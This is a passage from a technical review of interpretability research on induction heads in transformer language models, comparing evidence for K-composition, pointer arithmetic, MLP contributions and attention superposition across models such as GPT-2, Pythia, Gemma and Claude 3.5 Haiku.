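Each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ hardly changes while the other two are small, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. If $b$ and $c$ have their final values from the start, $a$ improves smoothly.

In the real model, forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token barely changed the shape of the loss curve. Supplying the whole first-layer step, including the copying, shortened the sudden drop from about 200,000 training iterations to about 75,000. When the researchers supplied the induction head's correct attention pattern, so that the model only had to learn to copy the label, the plateau disappeared.

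They conclude that the previous-token step, the match between query and key, and the copying develop together. Using more characters delayed the match but not the copying, while using more labels delayed the copying but not the match.

Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token severely slowed training. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads would otherwise have helped the second layer learn to copy, which fits the V-composition they found in the finished model.

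### Which inputs the simple circuit leaves out

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests the textbook circuit in another two-layer attention-only model, which adds positional information only to queries and keys. It uses causal scrubbing, described earlier, replacing the inputs that each hypothesis treats as irrelevant with inputs from an unrelated sequence.

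The researchers chose current tokens after which induction usually helps. Replacing the outputs of the model's two induction heads raised the loss on predictions after these tokens from 0.160 to 0.213. The table shows how much of this 0.053 increase disappeared when the heads received the real inputs that each hypothesis allowed. Each row adds to the one before it.

| Real inputs allowed | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
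|---|---|---|---|---|
| The textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| The same tokens through all first-layer heads, with average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The actual output of the previous-token head and three other heads for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The textbook circuit recovered only 35%. Its weakest assumption was that the query is a plain embedding of A. The induction heads also used transformed copies of the current token and information about other recent tokens, as in the model of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

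The three other heads in the last row are duplicate-token heads, and their outputs feed into the queries of the induction heads. The values in this model contain no positions, so copying A from an earlier occurrence gives the same result as copying it from the current position. These heads therefore don't implement pointer arithmetic, though they might appear to.

The researchers tested this by giving the induction heads the output that the three heads would have produced if each token had attended only to itself. The queries still recovered 97%. Finding that a duplicate-token head feeds an induction head's query therefore does not by itself establish pointer arithmetic.

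With that change, and with average attention for the previous-token head, the full hypothesis recovered 86%. Part of the gap arose because the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the apostrophe can take up two tokens, and the head attends from "ve" to "I". Treating these cases separately raised the figure to 89%.

Even the 91% version leaves some of the loss unexplained. The remaining inputs could include tokens more than two positions back, or context-dependent attention in the other first-layer heads. The percentages also compare average losses, so improvements on some tokens can cancel out errors on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a measure that avoids this problem.

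### What an MLP adds before the match

Models with MLPs have another way to change the queries and keys. Let $m_A$ be what the first MLP writes at a position where the token is A. At position 9, the residual stream then contains both $e_A$ and $m_A$. If the previous-token head is in a later layer, it can copy both from position 3 to position 4. With $P$ for that head's OV matrix, the induction head's score is

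$$s_{9,4} = (e_A + m_A)^\top W_{QK}\,P\,(e_A + m_A)$$

This expands into four terms (ignoring normalisation and any effect of context on the MLP), and the term with $m_A$ on both sides could account for all the matching. A test that allowed only plain embeddings would then find almost no matching, even though K-composition still supplies the shift. GPT-2 small's architecture allows this. *Talking Heads* examines K-composition from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, and head 4.11 comes after four MLPs.

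An MLP can make the match broader, for example by writing similar vectors for "Aunt" and "aunt". It can also make the match stricter. Suppose an earlier head has recorded the previous token, so that $u = 1$ if it was X, and $v = 1$ if the current token is A. A head that adds the two matches gives X A a score of 2 but still gives A alone a score of 1. A neuron that computes

$$\max(0,\; u + v - 1)$$

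is active only when both conditions hold. Such a neuron would let the induction head match the pair as a unit.

The small state-transition model and the protein model ESM-3, both discussed earlier, have MLPs on the path into the match.

### Neuron 1168 in GPT-2 small

An MLP can also detect that a token has occurred before. Neuron 1168 in the first layer of GPT-2 small does this with position information from duplicate-token head 0.5. Let $f(j)$ be the neuron's response to the position vector that the head copies from position $j$. If the token is new, the head contributes about $f(i)$, where $i$ is the current position. Earlier copies change this by

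$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\big(f(j) - f(i)\big)$$

The response $f$ falls roughly linearly with position, so the change is proportional to the average distance to the copies. An average distance of 100 tokens raises the neuron's activation by about 1. Other components roughly cancel the dependence on the current position, so the neuron doesn't simply respond to how early or late a token is in the text. It tends to be active on words that recur about once a paragraph, and not on common words with recent copies.

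Such a neuron could influence whether a later head searches for a match. Its activation couldn't specify which positions the head should attend to, because different sets of earlier positions can have the same average distance. Whether any later component uses the neuron for induction is still unknown.

### Ablation tests with MLPs

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares removing the top induction head with removing the MLP in the same layer. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP lowered the score for copying from context by 2.16, while removing the head lowered it by 1.41. In the GPT-2 models, removing the head had a weak or non-significant effect, as one would expect if several heads contribute to induction.

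The MLP result is weak evidence about the circuit. An MLP is much larger than one attention head, and removing all of it could disrupt many other computations. This MLP also can't have transformed A before the head made its match, because they are in the same layer, and in Pythia a layer's attention and MLP read the same input.

MLPs make head ablations harder to interpret too. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head can shift the inputs to an MLP enough to disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. Ablation can also understate a head's role, because an MLP that uses the output of two heads may still work reasonably well with one.

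There is better evidence that induction heads affect later MLPs. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence in its predictions. Removing the induction heads made most of these neurons in GPT-2 small much less active. But replacing the top induction head's output with its average over the repeated part of the text reduced one neuron's activation only from about 9 to about 8. That average doesn't identify the particular B, so the neuron probably responds to a general signal that induction has occurred.

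None of these ablations tests the path from an early MLP into the match. Testing that path would require patching only the MLP's contribution to the induction head's query at position 9, or only the copy of that contribution in the key at position 4.

### Attention superposition

A model may need more attention operations than it has heads. Neural networks can represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping groups of neurons, which researchers call superposition. Attention superposition is the same idea applied to heads, where several heads together carry out one operation and each also takes part in others.

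This is a stronger claim than saying that several induction heads add their outputs. In Singh and colleagues' model, each strong head performs recognisable induction by itself. With attention superposition, looking at one head at a time could be misleading.

*An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* describes an earlier example from Anthropic. One head produced an answer whether or not the earlier token was the right one, and a second head cancelled that answer when the token was wrong. Neither head's attention alone explains the result. But because the two heads had clearly separate tasks, Anthropic's researchers argued that this was closer to building a complex operation from simple ones than to superposition.

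In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the effect in an 18-layer language model. They trained a multitoken transcoder with 100,000 features to replace an attention layer. Each feature moves information using its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.

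The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and many used nearly the same combination of heads. This is consistent with a group of heads performing induction together, but also with several complete induction heads each doing the same thing on its own.

The evidence for sharing across layers is ambiguous in the same way. Jermyn and colleagues trained one set of features on the values from layers 4 and 10, which contained the model's clearest induction heads. The shared set needed about half as many active features as separate sets for the two layers. If both layers copy B independently, one shared feature could describe both copies, so the lower count doesn't show that the operation needs both layers. The researchers present all of these results as preliminary.

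*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different replacement, which breaks an attention layer into thousands of small units that each write in one direction. About 25% of the units corresponded to more than one original head. One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction only when B is "you", and heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute almost equally to it.

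Both of those heads perform induction, so this unit isn't clear evidence of superposition either. Two ordinary induction heads that copy many different tokens would each contribute to a unit for "you", and to similar units for other tokens. He and colleagues themselves say that induction mostly takes place in single heads.

*HeadVis* (2026), a later Anthropic paper by Luger, Kamath and colleagues, is more cautious than the first update. They suspect that some operations are spread over several heads but have no confirmed example in a real language model. They would count a behaviour as an example if it were hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several are viewed together. Induction shared among heads that are each recognisable induction heads wouldn't meet that standard.

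### Matching features instead of tokens

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied why induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend where they do. They split the residual stream into features, directions that often correspond to a recognisable property such as "first name". An attention score is then a sum of interactions, each between a query-side feature and a key-side feature, much like the earlier four-term expansion but with many more terms.

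In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" forward seem to combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". This is good causal evidence that the keys use features other than a copied token.

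The earlier step is similar to the textbook account. A group of heads carries information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it becomes a feature for "the last token was Aunt". But these heads also use content to find the previous token. Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features in the query and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work, so the heads may use position as well.

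A single attention score can also combine several matches. If a text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", one match is between "Mary" and "token after Mary", and another is between features for the names of aunts and uncles. Each match adds to the score separately, so a head might still attend to "Sue" after an experimenter removes one of them.

The intervention on "Sally" required changes to roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers prevented the other heads from changing where they attended, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough for the same effect. This suggests that many heads contribute from the start, and that others compensate by beginning to attend to the answer when some of the first group stop. A simple ablation would not separate these two effects.

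Some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku match on features largely unrelated to the token's identity. Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads often copy after a literal match, while middle-layer heads use looser matches. In a poem, one such head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the key contains a feature for a line break after that sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in literal induction.

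## How common each wiring is in trained models

The studies discussed so far count induction heads in many models, but none counts how many heads use each wiring, so any percentage for K-composition or pointer arithmetic would be a guess. The evidence does show which wirings researchers have found in each kind of model and how directly they tested for them.

Three claims are easy to confuse:

- A head's attention pattern looks like induction, because it attends from the second A to B.
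- The weights allow a particular composition, because a later head's keys, queries or values respond to what an earlier head writes.
- The model uses that composition, because changing only that connection changes where the later head attends or what it copies.

Most counts of induction heads establish only the attention pattern, which is the same for the standard circuit and pointer arithmetic.

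Removing the heads with the highest induction scores can show that they matter, but not how they are wired. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) removed the 250 highest-scoring heads from Llama2-70B, and the model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 59% to 1%. Removing 250 random heads lowered it to 50%.

An induction attention pattern doesn't guarantee copying. *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for the Penzai software toolkit, recorded the attention patterns of four induction heads on a repeated string of digits, then forced the same heads to use those patterns on a string without repetition. The model did not copy with any confidence.

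### Wirings found in each kind of model

| Model family | Wirings available | Wirings observed | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attention-only models with no positions in the residual stream | K-composition, with Q- and V-composition in support | K-composition supplies the shift; queries and values also use other first-layer heads | Weights, path patching, causal scrubbing |
| GPT-2 | The same, plus pointer arithmetic | K-composition in GPT-2 small; one brief report of pointer arithmetic | Weights and path patching for K-composition; no published measurements for pointer arithmetic |
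| RoPE models such as Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma | K-composition; pointer arithmetic only if earlier layers rebuild positions | Induction heads whose keys match the output of previous-token heads, though not yet shown in Qwen | Weights, and interventions on groups of heads |
| Masked diffusion models | Q-composition, usually together with K-composition | The same neighbour head feeds both queries and keys | Attention scores split by source, and ablation, in models with two or three layers |
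| Models with shifted keys | The built-in shift; also K-composition with two or more layers | The built-in shift in one-layer models and in some deeper ones | Training comparisons, and turning the shift off |
| Models with short convolutions | The built-in shift; also K-composition with two or more layers | None traced in a trained model | Proofs and constructions |

The third column lists only positive findings. K-composition appears in most rows partly because researchers have looked for it most often. In large RoPE models, for example, the main study tested whether keys match previous-token heads but ran no equivalent test for queries or values.

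### The case for K-composition as the standard wiring

The idea that K-composition is standard comes mainly from two early papers. Olsson and colleagues state that every induction head in the small models studied by Elhage and colleagues had the K-composition term and that it drove the head's attention. The evidence was the eigenvalue analysis described earlier.

However, "every" covers only heads that Elhage and colleagues had first picked out because their K-composition was higher than chance. The positive eigenvalues they then found in these heads' K-composition terms are still good evidence of matching, but a head that performed induction by another route might never have entered the set. They also published a detailed analysis of only one head, although Olsson and colleagues mention that the team had analysed others.

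Olsson and colleagues attribute the matching to K-composition "and to a lesser extent Q-composition", and expect more sophisticated heads to shift information in their queries as well. Later experiments with path patching and causal scrubbing found that induction heads in similar models do use extra information in their queries.

The case is weaker for larger models. Elhage and colleagues claim only that induction heads remain "at least partially relevant" in these models, and leave the evidence to a later paper. In that paper, Olsson and colleagues report that they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs. Instead, they followed 34 models through training, the largest with about 13 billion parameters, and saw the phase change in every model with more than one layer.

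This continuity is weak evidence about wiring. The researchers measured loss and attention patterns, which could look the same if the large models used pointer arithmetic or some mixture of circuits. They describe the inference from small models to large ones as an argument by analogy. They also suggest that larger models may develop kinds of Q- and K-composition that small models have too few heads to form.

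Two later experiments intervened directly on the keys in models with MLPs. One path-patched two induction heads in GPT-2 small, and the other removed features from keys in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both support a role for the keys, but together they cover only one name-completion task and a few example prompts.

### A match between previous-token heads and induction heads

Song and colleagues provide the broadest evidence about large RoPE models. They first trained a small RoPE model with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, including a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appeared twice.

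After about 2,000 training steps, the model abruptly learned to copy the second segment, even when the segments were longer or the tokens had different frequencies than in training. At the same time, the first head learned to attend to the previous token, and the second head's keys came to match what the first head wrote. All the weights could change during training, unlike in the proof by Cheng and colleagues, so this result is better evidence that training leads a small RoPE model to K-composition.

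The result also depended on varied data. When trained on fewer than about 740 different segments, the model didn't learn the general rule within 20,000 steps. When the set was small enough, it memorised the segments.

To look for the same match in language models, Song and colleagues multiplied an induction head's QK matrix by a previous-token head's OV matrix:

$$M = W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$$

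The K-composition score measures the size of this product. Their diagonal score instead measures how far its diagonal stands out:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean of the diagonal of } M - \text{mean of all entries of } M}{\text{standard deviation of all entries of } M}$$

A high score means that $M$ acts roughly like a multiple of the identity matrix, so a query for A matches most strongly with a key that contains a copy of A. If the head avoided matching tokens, the score would be negative.

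When the entries of $M$ average about zero, the diagonal score is close to the trace of $M$ divided by its Frobenius norm. In GPT-2 small, where heads have 64 dimensions, the score can't go much above $\sqrt{64} = 8$, and random matrices would typically score within about 0.04 of zero. A match that uses $k$ directions equally scores about $\sqrt{k}$. Song and colleagues set a cutoff of 2.3 for their later experiments, which is far above chance. A pair of heads must match in at least six directions to pass, so the cutoff excludes pairs that share only one or two strong directions.

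In GPT-2 small, pairs made from the ten strongest previous-token heads and the ten strongest induction heads had much higher diagonal scores than random pairs. The results were similar in the other models. The directions the previous-token heads wrote to most strongly also lined up with those the induction heads' keys read most strongly.

For RoPE models, the calculation leaves out the rotation, as if the query and key were at the same position. In the small model, including the rotation for distances of 5 to 20 tokens made little difference, but this check doesn't cover the hundreds of tokens over which induction in a language model often has to work.

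### Swapping heads and removing directions

Song and colleagues then tested whether these matches affect copying in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and eight RoPE models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: two Llama models, two Gemma models, Mistral, Falcon, OLMo and Pythia. They gave each model three copies of a random segment and measured how well it predicted the third.

In the first test, shuffling the QK matrices among a model's induction heads lowered the probability of the right token only slightly, while replacing them with matrices from random heads lowered it a lot. Shuffling and replacing the OV matrices of the previous-token heads gave the same pattern. The heads of each type therefore seem to be roughly interchangeable, as they would be if all the previous-token heads wrote to one shared subspace and all the induction heads read from it.

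This test doesn't separate keys from queries, because a QK matrix determines both. It was also limited for some models because few previous-token heads were listed. Mistral's list contains two, and Falcon's contains only one, so there was nothing to shuffle for Falcon.

The second test is more specific to keys. Song and colleagues estimated the shared subspace from the QK matrices of the induction heads, taking the $r$ directions that their keys read most strongly. With these directions as the columns of $V$, they edited the quarter of the model's heads with the highest induction scores in one of two ways:

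$$\text{keep:}\quad W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}\,VV^\top \qquad\qquad \text{remove:}\quad W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}\,(I - VV^\top)$$

The subspace had 50 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small and about 5% of the dimensions in the other models. Removing it greatly reduced copying accuracy, while keeping only this subspace reduced accuracy slightly. Both edits change the input to the keys and leave the queries unchanged.

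So in these models, the keys of induction heads get nearly all the information they need for copying from a small subspace of the residual stream. The experiment doesn't show which component put the information there. The researchers chose the subspace because the keys read from it, so removing it would disrupt a head even if the information came from position vectors, as in a GPT-2 pointer circuit. The evidence that previous-token heads are the source comes from the match between the weights. Together, the two results make a good case for K-composition in large RoPE models, though path patching from particular previous-token heads would make a stronger one.

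The lists contain 89 induction heads across the ten models, all of which match a previous-token head on the key side because matching was a condition for inclusion. Each list also stops at ten heads. The lists therefore don't show how common each wiring is, since they leave out how many induction heads failed the test and whether those that passed also use Q- or V-composition.

In many recent models, several query heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. Mistral's six listed induction heads use only two sets of keys, and Llama3-8B's ten use five. This clustering is a clue about the wiring, because K-composition would tend to produce it. Once a set of keys contains the previous token, any query head that uses those keys can perform induction by looking for the current token. The clustering also means that these models provide fewer independent examples of K-composition than they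 have induction heads.

### Copying digits in Gemma 7B

The Penzai tutorial follows the same kind of circuit in the other direction, from the induction heads to the output. It presents its analysis as exploratory and mostly uses a single string of 20 digits, repeated once. It found induction heads in blocks 5, 14, 20 and 21 of Gemma 7B. Copying the digits required at least one of four heads in blocks 20 and 21 (20.13, 21.1, 21.2 and 21.5), and any one of them was enough.

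The developers removed all four heads, then restored their effect on the output one path at a time. They measured the logit of the correct digit relative to the average logit of all ten digits.

| Path restored | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| Directly from the four heads to the output | +1.5 |
| Through the values of later attention heads | +1.1 |
| Through the queries and keys of later heads | −0.9 |
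| Through the MLPs, treated as linear | +3.7 |
| Through the nonlinear part of the MLPs | −1.7 |

The second row is V-composition, with the induction heads as the earlier heads. It strengthens the prediction of B after an induction head has found B, so it doesn't supply the one-position shift. The MLPs had the largest effect, which may explain why forcing the attention patterns onto a string without repetition didn't cause copying. The developers suspect that later MLPs suppress the copied digit unless the model has detected a repetition.

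None of this shows what feeds the queries and keys of the four heads. The Gemma-7B list of Song and colleagues partly fills this gap, since it includes heads 20.13 and 21.1, but it omits 21.2 and 21.5. Either omitted head may have failed the test for a key-side match, which would make it a good place to look for another wiring. Or it may have ranked lower on random tokens than on digits, and so not been tested.

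### Induction heads that behave differently

Induction heads in one model can also differ in which earlier occurrence they rely on most. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) examines five induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. It shows the attention patterns of four of them on a phrase from Shakespeare repeated seven times in a row.

| Head | Where it attends | When the third repetition is scrambled |
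|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the latest repetition | – |
| 4 | All repetitions about equally | Almost ignores it |
| 6 | Mostly the first repetition | – |
| 7 | All repetitions, including tokens around the expected one | Almost ignores it |

These differences don't imply different wirings. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values, and heads 1 and 4 share a set. The differences in their attention must therefore come from their queries. Their queries can differ without input from different earlier heads, because each head has its own query matrix. With RoPE, one query matrix could produce stronger attention at short distances while another produces about equal attention at all distances. Both heads could still attend to B by matching the same copy of A in B's key.

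In another experiment, Saanum and Schulz scrambled the phrase in three ways and gave the model each version three times, in random order, so the same tokens appeared in every version with different neighbours. Most of the heads attended more to the tokens that had followed the current token in earlier copies of the same version. Head 7 at first attended to all versions equally, and began to attend more to the matching one after three repetitions. They suggest that some form of learning from prediction errors may be involved.

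This experiment does give some information about the queries. In a model with a causal mask, later text doesn't change the keys at earlier positions. If a head attends to different earlier positions when the same token appears in a different version, its queries must contain more than the current token. Distance alone is an unlikely explanation because the versions came in random order. Earlier layers must therefore have added information about the surrounding text to the queries, which is Q-composition in a broad sense.

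The extra information helps the head choose among several earlier occurrences of A, but the step from A to B could still come from the keys, as it does in the two-layer models. Saanum and Schulz examined only attention patterns, so they can't separate these contributions, though path patching into the keys alone could.
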